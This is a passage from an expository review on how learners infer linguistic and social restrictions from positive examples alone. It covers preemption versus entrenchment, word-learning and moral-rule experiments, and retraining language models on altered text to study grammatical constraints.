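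Under preemption, only a competing form with much the same meaning counts as evidence against a verb use. If a speaker wants to say that Dad caused the giggling and consistently says "made the baby giggle", the listener can infer that "giggled the baby" was not available. Bowerman thought this applied preemption too broadly, because such sentences are seldom exact synonyms. "John stood the baby up" suggests that he lifted the baby, while "John made the baby stand up" could mean that he gave an order. A speaker who uses the longer form once may therefore have chosen it for its meaning. Boyd and Goldberg reply that the evidence is statistical, and becomes convincing only when speakers keep choosing the longer form in situations where the shorter one would have suited them at least as well.

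Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle holds that speakers keep a rule covering N items only if it has at most N/ln N exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm. A rule covering 100 verbs can therefore have up to 21 exceptions. Yang derives this limit from the time a speaker would take to search a list of exceptions before applying the rule. If the list is too long, it is quicker to memorise what each verb does.

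The limit on exceptions grows more slowly than the vocabulary, so a child can abandon a rule without ever being corrected. Suppose a child knows 20 verbs that might take the pattern of "gave the museum a painting", and has heard 14 of them in it. The other 6 are apparent exceptions, and the limit for 20 verbs is 6, so the child adopts the rule and may say "donate the museum a painting". Later the child knows 100 such verbs and has heard 70 of them in the pattern. The proportion is the same, but the 30 apparent exceptions now exceed the limit of 21, so the rule fails. The child must then keep to the verbs already heard in the pattern, or look for a narrower group of verbs over which a rule still works. On this account, it makes no difference how often the child has heard "donate".

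### Teaching people new words

The clearest way to test preemption is to invent a word and control which sentences people hear it in. In *How children constrain their argument structure constructions*, Brooks and Tomasello (1999) used this method to test both preemption and Pinker's semantic classes. They taught two invented verbs to 96 children, 32 in each of three groups aged about two and a half, four and a half, and six to seven. Some children heard an invented verb only in sentences like "The cow is chamming", while others also heard "Ernie's making the cow cham". An experimenter then asked, "What did Ernie do to the cow?", which invites the answer "Ernie chammed the cow".

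Six- and seven-year-olds who had heard both kinds of sentence were less than half as likely to say things like "chammed the cow" as those who had heard only "The cow is chamming". This is good evidence that a competing form changes what children say, because the experimenters decided which sentences each child heard. It is weaker evidence that the children thought "chammed the cow" was wrong. They had just heard a phrase that answered the question, and might have reused it because it came to mind first.

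Boyd and Goldberg tested adults on adjectives such as "asleep" and "afraid", which English speakers avoid putting before a noun. Participants saw two animals on a screen, each labeled with an adjective, and described the one that moved. They could say "the asleep cow" or "the cow that's asleep". Some labels were invented adjectives of the same form, such as "ablim" and "adax".

Twenty adults did the task without first hearing any of the invented adjectives like "ablim". They put them before the noun 62% of the time, compared with 20% for real adjectives like "asleep" and 88% for invented ones like "chammy". They had apparently already learned something about the whole class that includes "asleep", and applied it cautiously to new members. Another twenty adults first heard the experimenter use two of the four adjectives like "ablim" three times each, in phrases like "the pig that was ablim".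 This group put the four adjectives before the noun only 24% of the time. The rate was 20% for the two they had heard and 28% for the two they hadn't, a difference small enough to be chance.

So six sentences had a large effect, which extended to words the participants had not heard. But these adults already knew how "asleep" and "afraid" behave, and only had to recognise that "ablim" was similar. A child learning the class for the first time would presumably need many more examples.

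"The pig that was ablim" also contains a use of "ablim", so this result fits entrenchment as well as preemption. To separate the two explanations, the adults in a further experiment heard sentences such as "The fox that was ablim and proud of itself moved to the star". English doesn't allow "the proud of itself fox", so the speaker would have had to use this form even if "ablim" had no restrictions. Boyd and Goldberg found that participants discounted such sentences as evidence of a restriction, which they should not have done if every use of a word counted equally. The participants seem to have considered why the speaker chose the form, which is also what separates strong from weak sampling in the office example.

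### Why word counts cannot easily separate the accounts

Every preempting sentence also contains the verb, so it counts as evidence under entrenchment too. Frequent verbs tend to be frequent in most of the patterns that allow them. If people dislike "disappeared the rabbit" more than "vanished the rabbit", the reason could be that they have heard "disappear" more often, or that they have heard "made the rabbit disappear" more often. Boyd and Goldberg searched a large collection of American English and found that the causative phrase with "disappear" was about ten times as common as the one with "vanish".

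A few verbs do differ in a useful way. The table uses Wang and colleagues' counts from their transcripts of children and caregivers. The causative uses are sentences such as "You made me laugh".

| Verb | All uses as a verb | Causative uses | Causative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| laugh | 1,781 | 99 | 5.6% |
| cry | 6,166 | 49 | 0.8% |
| sleep | 8,614 | 33 | 0.4% |
| sneeze | 461 | 31 | 6.7% |
| smile | 724 | 15 | 2.1% |

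"Cry" is more than three times as common as "laugh", but it has only half as many causative uses. "Mom cried the baby" should therefore sound worse than "Mom laughed the baby" if entrenchment is the whole explanation, and better if preemption is. But a difference between two verbs could have many other causes, and across larger sets of verbs the two counts usually rise together. Ambridge and colleagues cite earlier studies of locative and dative sentences in which the correlations were 0.7 and 0.9. A correlation of 0.9 makes it very hard to separate the two counts' effects on people's judgements statistically.

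In their 2015 study, Ambridge and colleagues therefore tested each count in a separate model. Seventy-two children aged five to six, 72 aged nine to ten and 72 adults rated sentences on a five-point scale of faces from sad to happy. The children were helping a toy dog that was learning English and sometimes said things that were "a bit silly". The errors involved 32 verbs and several patterns, including "Bart carried Lisa the box" and "Homer poured the cup with water". The researchers took the frequencies from 200 million words of British television subtitles.

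The two older groups gave lower ratings to errors with more frequent verbs. For each unit of log frequency, the rating fell by 0.13 points among nine- and ten-year-olds and by 0.16 among adults. If these were natural logarithms, an adult would rate an error about 0.4 points lower when the verb was ten times as common. Five- and six-year-olds showed no such effect. The frequency of the closest competing form had no detectable effect at any age.

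This result favours entrenchment, but the two counts were not equally accurate. A computer program counted every use of each verb, but to estimate how often a verb occurred in the competing pattern, two people classified a random sample of 100 sentences and scaled up the count. Ambridge and colleagues report that causatives like "made the baby giggle" make up about 0.4% of uses in speech to children. At that rate, about two samples in three would contain none, so the estimate for a verb could be zero even if people had heard hundreds of examples. Such errors would tend to hide a real preemption effect. The problem is smaller for dative and locative sentences, where the competing form is more common.

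Ambridge and colleagues themselves warned against drawing firm conclusions from a single null result. They suggested that preemption and entrenchment may not be separate mechanisms. Instead, all the patterns that could express what a speaker wants to say might compete, and those more frequent with the verb and closer to the intended meaning would have an advantage. A very close and frequent competitor would then produce what looks like preemption, and many weaker ones would produce what looks like entrenchment.

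Studies of "un-" verbs also suggest that several influences work together. In Ambridge's 2012 study, 18 people in each of the same three age ranges rated "un-" forms of 48 verbs. They disliked ungrammatical forms such as "unclose" more when the plain verb was common and when a common alternative, such as "open", was available. They also preferred "un-" forms of verbs whose meanings were typical of those that take "un-", such as covering or fastening. In *Children Use Statistics and Semantics in the Retreat from Overgeneralization*, Blything, Ambridge and Lieven (2014) asked children aged three to six to produce "un-" forms, and found that preemption still had an effect after they controlled for entrenchment. Most studies of whole sentences had found the opposite. "Open" may be an unusually strong competitor because its meaning is so close to that of "unclose".

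By 2018 five papers had reached seemingly contradictory conclusions. *Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment in the Retreat from Verb Overgeneralization* (Ambridge, Barak and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed earlier data, extended one of the experiments and combined the results in a meta-analysis. It found both effects, which makes it less likely that either was an accident of one set of verbs. But combining the studies cannot remove the overlap between the two word counts.

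*The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* (Ambridge and 21 colleagues, *Cognition*, 2020) reported similar results for causative sentences in English, Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese and K'iche', a Mayan language. The results from the first four languages broadly supported all three factors: semantics, entrenchment and preemption. The evidence from K'iche' was weaker, and the researchers considered the word counts for that language unreliable. They also built a single learning model that produced all three effects. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at about 0.75 for verbs it had been trained on and about 0.50 for new ones. The drop suggests that much of the model's success came from what it had learned about particular verbs.

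### The same sentences with different meanings

An invented language can separate preemption from entrenchment because the experimenter can keep every word the same and change only what the sentences mean. Samara, Wonnacott and Ambridge, in *Statistical learning of restricted generalizations in an artificial language*, taught such a language to 80 English-speaking adults. Its sentences had a verb followed by one of two particles, "gos" or "kem". The participants heard these sentences while watching animations:

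- "chila gos", 64 times
- "tombat kem", 64 times
- "coomo gos", 32 times
- "coomo kem", 32 times

"Chila" therefore never occurred with "kem", while "coomo" showed that a verb could take both particles. In the preemption condition, the particles had nearly the same meaning. "Gos" corresponded to "he dropped the ball" and "kem" to "he made the ball drop", so whenever the speaker said "chila gos", they might have said "chila kem" instead. In the entrenchment condition, "gos" still meant that somebody acted on the ball, but "kem" meant that the ball dropped by itself. "Chila gos" was therefore frequent but did not compete with "chila kem".

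Participants next rated new sentences, including "chila kem" and "panjol kem". The verb "panjol" did not appear in training, so they had no evidence about its restrictions. If they rated "chila kem" lower than "panjol kem", the 64 uses of "chila gos" must have made "chila kem" seem less acceptable. Entrenchment predicts this result in both conditions, but preemption predicts it only in the condition where the particles mean nearly the same thing.

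The results matched what preemption predicts. Samara and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the preemption condition, a Bayes factor of about 139 favored the hypothesis that "chila kem" was less acceptable than "panjol kem" over the hypothesis of no difference. In the entrenchment condition, the factor was 0.09, which means the results were about 11 times as probable if there was no difference. The pattern was similar when participants produced sentences themselves.

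Samara, Wonnacott and colleagues later reported five studies with this kind of training in *Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment* (2023). Some taught adults and others children, and some used nouns instead of verbs. All five found strong evidence for preemption but no entrenchment effect, and three found evidence that entrenchment had no effect. The researchers conclude that forms compete only when they express the same or similar meanings.

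This is stronger evidence about cause than the ratings of English verbs, because both groups heard the same words equally often. It may not be a complete test of entrenchment, though. In the entrenchment condition, the animations for "chila" always showed somebody acting on the object. Participants never saw the event that "chila kem" would describe, so they had no reason to expect to hear it. Outside the laboratory, a child who hears "laugh" thousands of times will also often see one person make another laugh. The speaker might then say "He made her laugh", which is a competing form, or just "She laughed", which leaves out the cause. If sentences like "She laughed" count as partial competitors, a verb's total frequency could predict people's ratings even though unrelated uses have no effect. That would reconcile the rating studies with the results from invented languages, and it is close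 to the competition account that Ambridge and colleagues proposed in 2015.

### Learning how much verbs vary

How strongly a verb's absence from a pattern suggests a restriction also depends on how other verbs behave. If a learner hears a verb five times in only one of two patterns, it can probably appear in the other too when nearly every verb in the language takes both, but the same five uses are strong evidence of a restriction when nearly every verb keeps to one. The Bayesian model of Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott uses the input to estimate simultaneously how each verb's uses divide between patterns and how much verbs in general tend to alternate.

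In a simplified version with two patterns, the learner starts as though it had already heard a new verb *a* times in each pattern. A small *a* represents the belief that verbs usually keep to one pattern, and a large *a* represents the belief that they usually take both about equally. After *n* real uses, all in the same pattern, the probability that the next use will be in the other pattern is *a*/(2*a* + *n*).

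| Uses heard, all in one pattern | If verbs rarely alternate (*a* = 0.1) | If verbs usually alternate (*a* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 8% | 48% |
| 5 | 2% | 40% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 14% |

In both columns the estimate falls as the verb becomes more familiar, so the learner will overgeneralize rare verbs more than common ones. Perfors and colleagues' full model estimates *a* from the verbs the learner has already heard, without any particular restriction built in. The model reproduced the main results of experiments in which Elizabeth Wonnacott, Elissa Newport and Michael Tanenhaus taught adults an invented language. This shows that a general learning method can escape Baker's paradox, at least when it is given the patterns to compare.

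Researchers often classify this model as an account of entrenchment, as *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* does. But if the two patterns mean the same thing, every use in the table is also preempting evidence. The same applies to the experiments by Wonnacott, Newport and Tanenhaus, in which the two patterns had the same meaning. Perek and Goldberg (2015) note that participants in those experiments were less willing to use frequent verbs in a pattern they had not heard them in, and describe this as entrenchment. Because the uses participants had heard were also preempting evidence, the result doesn't conflict with the findings of Samara and colleagues.

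Perek and Goldberg gave the patterns in their experiments different functions, and adults then relied less on which pattern they had heard each verb in. They tended to use whichever pattern suited the situation, especially if they had heard even a minority of the verbs in both. Participants who had heard every verb in only one pattern were more cautious, but even they sometimes used a verb in the other. A further experiment showed that participants could remember which pattern each verb had occurred in. They seem to have decided that not having heard a verb in a pattern was not important enough to stop them from saying what they meant.

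### Do children hear enough competing sentences?

The experiments leave little doubt that a competing form can teach a restriction, but it is less clear whether children hear enough competing forms. Morgan estimated that a child hears 4,280,000 sentences. At the rates in Wang and colleagues' transcripts, about 85 of these would be causative sentences with "laugh" and only about 13 would be causative sentences with "smile". Samara and colleagues used 64 examples of each restricted verb, presented within a short period to participants who had little else to learn. For a child learning over several years, 85 examples might be enough to learn the restriction on "laugh", but 13 might be too few for "smile".

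Children who hear too little evidence about one verb could combine evidence across verbs. If they group "smile" with "laugh", for example because both express emotion, each "made me laugh" they hear also counts a little against "smiled the baby". Adults in Boyd and Goldberg's experiment did something similar when they applied what they had heard about two adjectives to two others. In an experiment by Perek and Goldberg (2017), adults learned six invented verbs and two patterns with slightly different meanings. When one verb appeared in only one pattern, even in situations that suited the other, participants became more cautious about extending that verb and the other familiar verbs beyond the patterns they had heard. With completely new verbs, they still chose the pattern that matched the meaning.

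The Tolerance Principle allows three exceptions to a rule over six verbs, so a single restricted verb should have left the rule intact. The participants' use of new verbs fits this, but the principle doesn't explain their caution with the familiar ones. The effect of word frequency on ratings of English errors is also difficult to explain if only the number of exceptions matters. Yang could reply that ratings partly measure how familiar a sentence sounds, and that adults learning a small invented language may not use the same method as children. A fairer test would be to teach young children languages that differ only in whether the number of exceptions is just below or just above the limit, with each verb equally frequent across the languages.

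## What people infer from examples of what is allowed

Adults who hear one Dalmatian called a "fep" will probably guess that the word means "dog", but those who hear it used for three Dalmatians will probably guess that it means "Dalmatian", even though nobody has said that a terrier is not a fep. Speakers learn the restrictions on English verbs over many thousands of sentences, but people in experiments like this get only a few examples, so researchers can see how much those few change a guess.

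### One Dalmatian or three

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, asked 22 university students to help a puppet called Mr. Frog, who spoke a different language. The students saw one or three photographs of objects with an invented name, then picked out the other objects with that name from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. Two groups of 36 children aged three and four did similar tasks with toys.

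The table shows how often people extended the name to other objects of the same everyday kind, such as from a Dalmatian to a Labrador. The figures are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

| Examples shown | Adults | Children choosing toys | Children answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 76% | 31% | 40% |
| Three of one narrow kind, such as Dalmatians | 16% | 13% | 6% |
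| Three of one everyday kind, such as different dogs | 91% | 47% | 75% |

The size principle predicts that people will narrow the word to Dalmatians after seeing three of them, as they did, because three Dalmatians would be an unlikely coincidence if the word meant "dog". Discarding contradicted meanings would not be enough to produce this change, since "dog" fits three Dalmatians as well as it fits one. Nor did people simply become more cautious as they saw more examples, because three different dogs made adults more willing to extend the name to other dogs.

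Among the children who answered yes or no, those shown one object heard it named three times, so they heard the word as often as those shown three objects. Those shown one object still extended the word more widely, which suggests that children consider the number of separate examples and not just how often they hear the word. Children also generalized much less from one object than adults did. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults may have learned from long experience that a new word usually names an everyday kind.

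### Examples seen one at a time

In 2011 John Spencer and colleagues proposed that comparison, rather than reasoning about coincidences, could explain the effect. People who see three Dalmatians side by side can notice what they share, and may remember those features better when choosing. The researchers therefore showed the examples one at a time, for a second each. The effect then appeared to reverse, with adults extending the name more widely after three similar examples than after one. The evidence for the reversal was weak, because the 95% confidence intervals in both experiments included zero.

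In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) noticed that the studies also presented the trials in different orders. Adults in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment saw the single examples first, while those in Spencer's main experiments saw the sets of three similar examples first. Lewis and Frank varied timing, order and two other details across 12 experiments, each with 50 online participants. The table gives the range of effect sizes in standard deviations. A positive number means people generalized more widely from one example than from three similar ones.

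| Trials shown first | Examples shown together | Examples shown one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| One example | 1.10 to 1.27 | 1.24 to 1.43 |
| Three similar examples | −0.04 to 0.02 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

Timing made little difference when the single examples came first, so side-by-side comparison can't be the whole explanation. Lewis and Frank think that people who had already seen three green peppers treated a later single pepper as a fourth example. But the result was similar when the later pepper had a different name, which weakens this explanation because a different name should have suggested a different category. The participants may have paid little attention to the names, or they may have repeated their earlier choices. Neither possibility explains why the effect reversed when the examples appeared one at a time, and Lewis and Frank call their explanation of that reversal highly speculative.

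The order of trials can't explain Xu and Tenenbaum's results with children, since each child saw either single examples or sets of three. But in 2015, Gavin Jenkins, Spencer and colleagues found a different problem when they tested children aged three to five. On the Bayesian account, children who know more about the categories should narrow a word's meaning more after three similar examples. Instead, the more knowledgeable children extended the word more widely than less knowledgeable children and adults did. Lewis and Frank tested only adults, so their experiments don't answer this objection. The effect is well established in adults, at least when single examples come first, but how it develops in children is less clear.

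### What a teacher leaves out

Three Dalmatians suggest a narrow meaning for a word only if whoever chose them could have chosen other dogs. In another study that Xu and Tenenbaum published in 2007, people narrowed the meaning when a teacher who knew the word had picked the examples, but not when a learner who didn't know it had picked them. Lewis and Frank, who repeated that study in 2016, warn that small details of an experiment's design can change the size of such effects.

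A helpful teacher's choices can be more informative than random draws. Three random draws from all dogs might all be Dalmatians, but a teacher who meant "dog" would probably include a terrier to prevent a misunderstanding. The same applies to demonstrations. Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that a squeaking toy also does something else. If a teacher who knew of another function would show it 90% of the time, and she shows only the squeak, the child's estimate should fall to about 9%. But somebody who sets off the squeak by accident might have only a 5% chance of setting off the other function too. In that case, seeing only the squeak should lower the child's estimate to about 49%.

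Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues tested this in 2011 with preschoolers and a toy that had several hidden functions. Some children watched an adult deliberately demonstrate one function, while others watched an adult who seemed unfamiliar with the toy discover the same function by accident. A third group saw an adult begin a lesson but break off after showing the function, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Children who received the complete lesson played almost exclusively with the function they had been shown, while the other groups explored more widely. The interrupted lesson is especially useful evidence because those children also saw a knowledgeable adult demonstrate the function deliberately, but that adult might have had more to show them.

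In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after watching the same lesson given to an adult. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that another child probably knows about as much as the child overhearing the lesson, so a lesson that is complete for one should be complete for the other. A teacher might leave out functions that an adult already knows. Treating a lesson as complete saves time when it is, but the children who did so here missed functions they could have found by playing.

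Young children may not always need a teacher to infer a rule. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Marco Schmidt and colleagues report that three-year-olds inferred norms from an adult's behaviour even when nothing the adult said or did indicated one. The children objected when somebody else acted differently, which shows that they took the action as a restriction on what others should do. These findings don't directly contradict the toy experiments, since a child may think that others should copy an action without thinking that a toy has only one function.

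### How far a prohibition extends

The same preference for smaller rules can make people more permissive if the examples are violations. A violation is a positive example of what is forbidden, so a learner who chooses the smallest set that contains the violations treats more actions as allowed. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) uses the size principle this way to explain why many moral rules forbid causing harm but don't require people to prevent it.

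In these experiments, as described in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw examples in which somebody did something that caused a bad outcome. When they then judged new cases, they counted other harmful actions as violations, but not failures to prevent a bad outcome. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that one example of somebody intentionally causing the outcome was enough for participants to infer that the rule covered only actions.

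The size principle alone seems too weak to explain an inference from one example. If half of all possible violations of the broader rule were failures to prevent the outcome, a single harmful action would favour the narrower rule by only two to one, although three would favour it by eight to one. The participants must already have expected rules to be about actions. This expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn it because most rules they encounter are about actions.

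People also have to infer whom a prohibition covers. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) tested this with 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight. Participants saw members of one of two unfamiliar groups break an unfamiliar rule. Adults could infer from a handful of violations whether the rule applied broadly or narrowly, and by age seven children drew such inferences in the same way. People may therefore conclude that a rule applies only to their own group because of the examples they have seen, without any built-in tribal bias.

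### When no rule covers the case

Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, asked what people conclude about an action that the rules don't mention. They call the assumption that it is allowed the principle of natural liberty, and the assumption that it is forbidden the principle of residual prohibition. In two experiments, with 114 and 49 online participants, people who had learned prohibitions tended to treat an unmentioned action as allowed, while those who had learned permissions answered no differently from chance.

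In another experiment, with 93 participants, people who had learned permissions answered very differently from those who had learned prohibitions. A group who had learned both kinds of rule answered more like those who had learned prohibitions, which suggests some tendency towards default-allow. *Unspoken Rules* (2018), by Nichols and Gaus, reports the same pattern across several experiments. The tendency was weaker when the unmentioned action could do harm.

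Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the test and added rules about what one must do. Adults read about a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn, and about a rule book for mice. The book had only two rules, one about the red barn and one about the yellow. The adults then rated whether a mouse called Marky could visit the green barn. Forty adults saw each kind of rule. The researchers also gave a simpler version of the story to 103 children aged four to six.

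| Rule for the red and yellow barns | Adults' average rating for the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible) | Children who said it was okay to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Mice may visit | 1.93 | 11 of 34 |
| Mice must not visit | 5.74 | 25 of 35 |
| Mice must visit | 4.02 | 10 of 33 |

The difference between permissions and prohibitions clearly appeared again in the adults' answers. The children's answers were less decisive, and their result for permissions fell just short of statistical significance. Older children were more likely than younger ones to infer from prohibitions that everything else is allowed. These results are preliminary because Stegall and colleagues had tested only 103 of their planned 120 children.

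Adults and children tended to respond in opposite ways to rules about what mice must do. Most children thought that a mouse required to visit two barns could not enter another. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children enforce rules strictly, or confuse what somebody ought to do with what they can do. The researchers interpret the adults' answers as default-allow, but the evidence for this is weaker than it was for prohibitions. The adults' average rating of 4.02 was not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5, and the ratings varied widely, so many adults may have disagreed with one another. On a separate question, however, adults tended to say that visiting the green barn was not forbidden.

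### Why people choose one default or the other

The form of the rules has the clearest effect in these experiments. If mice could go anywhere, there would be little reason to say that they may visit the red barn, so stating the permission suggests that entry is normally restricted. Likewise, a rule against entering the red barn would be unnecessary if every barn were closed. One of Gaus and Nichols's participants reasoned that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule specifying that". Children make the same inference when a teacher shows only one function of a toy. The inference depends on the teacher knowing the rules and trying to state them fully.

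The adults who read about Marky had unusually strong grounds for this inference because the story said that the book contained only two rules. An employee who hears two rules on the first day at work seldom knows whether there are others, so the absence of a prohibition is weaker evidence that something is allowed, just as an interrupted lesson is weaker evidence that a toy does nothing else.

A stated permission also differs from an example of a permitted action. "You may delete these three files" suggests that deleting files requires permission and that other files may be protected, while a user who just deletes three files has stated no rule. The barn experiments used only stated rules, so they can't show which default people would infer from watching mice enter the red and yellow barns. The toy experiments suggest that a deliberate demonstration would imply more about the other barns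 than an ordinary visit would.

The harm a mistake could do should also matter. Gaus and Nichols argue that default-allow suits open societies, where new situations keep arising and people need freedom to explore them. People tend less towards default-allow when an action is harmful, which suggests that they take possible damage into account. But nobody is harmed if Marky enters the wrong barn in an experiment, so answers to a hypothetical question can't show how cautious people would be with somebody else's property.

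Culture may also influence the default. Stegall and colleagues suggest that adults in Western countries may assume they are free to do as they like once they have met their obligations, while adults in societies with stricter norms may infer that the same obligations rule out other actions. Their study did not compare cultures, so this remains a hypothesis.

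## Training language models to test learning without correction

A language model that learns only from text is in roughly the position of Gold's learner. Its training data consist almost entirely of sentences that somebody produced, and no label marks which of the sentences missing from the data are ungrammatical. Transcripts of family conversations may include a few errors and corrections, but the model only learns to predict those words like any others. Companies usually train chatbots further on people's ratings of their answers, which supplies negative evidence. The models in these experiments had no such training.

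If a language model trained without correction rates "Mom laughed the baby" as worse than "Mom made the baby laugh", its training text must have contained enough evidence for at least one kind of learner. Researchers can look for that evidence by removing particular sentences and training another model from scratch on the rest.

### Improbable or ungrammatical?

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. When training raises the probability of the word that actually came next, it therefore takes probability away from the others. In the usual method, the immediate push against each of the other words is proportional to the probability the model had given it. If a model gives "them" a probability of 5% and "purple" 0.001% after "She donated", and the next word is "books", the push against "them" is 5,000 times as strong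 as the push against "purple". Prediction training thus includes a form of indirect negative evidence.

But the same training step also changes the model's predictions for similar words and sentences, so training on one sentence can make another more probable even if nobody has said it. Training also lowers the probability of grammatical sentences that happen to be missing from the training data. And because these models never give any string a probability of zero, they have no built-in way to separate rare sentences from impossible ones.

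Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that grammaticality has nothing to do with probability. Presumably neither his example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", nor the same words in reverse order had ever occurred in English, yet English speakers recognise that only the original order is grammatical. This is a good objection to estimating probability by counting past sentences, but a model can also generalize from them. In 2000 Fernando Pereira built a simple statistical model that grouped words into classes, and it made Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed version.

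Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin argued in 2017 that a sentence's probability, adjusted for its length and the frequency of its words, can predict how acceptable people find it. But the adjustment doesn't remove every influence unrelated to grammar, such as the plausibility of what the sentence describes. "The toddler repealed the tariff" is grammatical and its words aren't especially rare, but it is still improbable because toddlers don't repeal tariffs.

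Researchers therefore usually compare two sentences that differ as little as possible. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, show why this helps with English passives. Few people have heard "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" or "One hour was lasted by the meeting", but speakers accept the passive of "defenestrate" and reject that of "last". Leong and Linzen measure how much a sentence's score falls when it changes from active to passive, which they call the passive drop. The table illustrates this with invented log probabilities.

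| Verb | Active sentence | Passive sentence | Passive drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| defenestrate | −40 | −44 | 4 |
| last | −25 | −37 | 12 |

If these are natural logarithms, the bad passive is about 1,100 times as probable as the good one, because "defenestrate" is so rare. The bad passive's drop is still three times as large. The comparison removes most of the effect of rare words, but it measures only how much less probable one form is than another under the model. A researcher has to decide how large a drop counts as a restriction.

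Human judgements don't provide an obvious cut-off either. Leong and Linzen collected usable ratings from 60 English speakers on a scale from 0 to 100. Passives scored about 9 points below their actives for verbs such as "hit" and "drop", and an average of about 62 points below for "last", "require" and "take". Nearly everyone rejected "Seventeen minutes was lasted by her speech". When "required" replaced "lasted", the ratings split into a high group and a low group, so a middling average may reflect almost nobody's opinion.

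### What models learn about passives

Restrictions on the passive make a good test because children must learn at least some of them from their own language. English speakers can't say "Two buttons are had by the shirt", but speakers of Kinyarwanda can say the equivalent. Leong and Linzen trained five models on 100 million words of web text, each from a different random starting point. The models had the same design as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

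Across 28 verbs, the models' passive drops correlated with people's at about 0.9. A simpler model that used only sequences of up to three words reached 0.68, partly because "was lasted by" is a very rare sequence. This is good evidence that ordinary text contains enough information to learn that "last" resists the passive. It is weaker evidence that the models had solved Baker's paradox, because the verbs in this test that allow the passive were all fairly common, unlike "defenestrate", and had probably occurred in the passive many times in the training text. On another team's set of 475 verbs, the correlation fell to 0.42, although the human ratings in that set were also less consistent.

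Leong and Linzen then changed the training text. In the original text, "drop" occurred 3,279 times in active sentences with an object and 1,146 times in the passive. The corresponding counts for "last" were 723 and 4. The researchers deleted all but 18 of the passives with "drop", along with a few actives, so that its ratio of actives to passives matched that of "last", about 181 to 1. They did this for 12 pairings of an ordinary verb with a restricted one. In every pairing, the ordinary verb's passive drop increased by 2 to 4 points. If the scores are natural logarithms, its passive became about 7 to 55 times less probable relative to its active.

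In nearly every case, the drop for the passive was still much smaller with the ordinary verb than with the restricted verb. The ratio of actives to passives therefore affects what the models learn, but other evidence must matter too. The experiment also can't separate preemption from entrenchment, because an active sentence is both another use of the verb and a competing way to say the same thing.

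Meaning is one candidate for the other evidence. Passives tend to suit verbs whose object is affected by the action, and an hour isn't affected by a meeting that lasts an hour. To make "last" look more like "drop", Leong and Linzen substituted it for "drop" in some sentences, so that a pilot "lasted" a bomb into the water. Changes of this kind reduced the passive drop for "cost" and "resemble", but not consistently for "last". They had altered only the uses of "last" with an object, and most of its uses have none.

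Their final experiment added an invented verb that occurred only in active sentences. Some models saw it in sentences where the object was strongly affected, like "The thief robbed the jewelry store", and others saw it in sentences like "The property bordered the national park". The passive drop grew as the verb became more frequent, as entrenchment predicts. Leong and Linzen also count the result for meaning as support for their hypothesis, but it was the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The verb that affected its object should have been easier to put in the passive, but it had the larger drop. The difference was barely significant, and the two groups of models were tested on different sentences, so it is best to draw no conclusion from it.

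### Verbs heard in only one pattern

A model might learn a verb's restrictions from the words that appear around it, even when counts of the verb's patterns don't help. Misra and Kim (2024) tested this in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, using much smaller models trained on 4.2 million words of speech to young children. In that speech, 26 verbs occurred in only one of the two dative patterns. For example, "deliver" and "say" appeared only in sentences like "you delivered mail to me" and "you said goodbye to part of the train". Linguists class 12 of the 26 verbs as allowing both patterns and 14 as restricted.

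The models rated the unseen pattern as more acceptable for verbs such as "deliver" than for verbs such as "say". Every verb had occurred in only one pattern, so they can't have learned this difference from which patterns each verb occurred in. Something else in the sentences, perhaps the kinds of things people deliver and say, must have helped. However, Misra and Kim tried models of various sizes and settings and chose the final one partly because it did best on this same test. The result therefore shows that some small model can make the distinction, but not that models of this kind generally do.

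Misra and Kim then taught the models an invented verb, "pilked", from a single sentence, adjusting only the numbers that represented the new word. The models gave higher probability to the pattern they had not seen after learning from "Jenny pilked me the ball" than after learning from "Jenny pilked the ball to me". Three-year-olds in a 2007 experiment showed the same asymmetry. The comparison for the models is weaker because each direction used a different set of test sentences, and one set may have been more predictable.

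The main experiment varied the sentence that introduced the verb in 756 ways for each pattern. How readily the models extended the verb depended on whether the words after it came in the order English speakers usually prefer, which puts short phrases, pronouns and things already mentioned early. "Laura pilked her a box with blocks" fits this preference, while "Mark pilked a cup with water her" violates it. Misra and Kim compare the models to laboratory animals, which can suggest what to test in people, and don't claim that children work the same way. They propose experiments in which children learn verbs from sentences of both kinds.

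Evidence about a pattern can also come from sentences that don't use it. According to Misra and Kim, Qing Yao and colleagues retrained models on altered text in 2025 and traced the models' preference for short phrases first in dative sentences to a general tendency in English to put shorter phrases before longer ones. Removing every dative sentence from the training text may therefore still leave some evidence about datives.

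### Removing the competing sentences

Wang and colleagues retrained language models to separate preemption from entrenchment. The models had 115 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. The researchers replaced inflected forms with the basic word, changing "laughed" and "laughing" to "laugh", so that all uses of a verb could be counted together.

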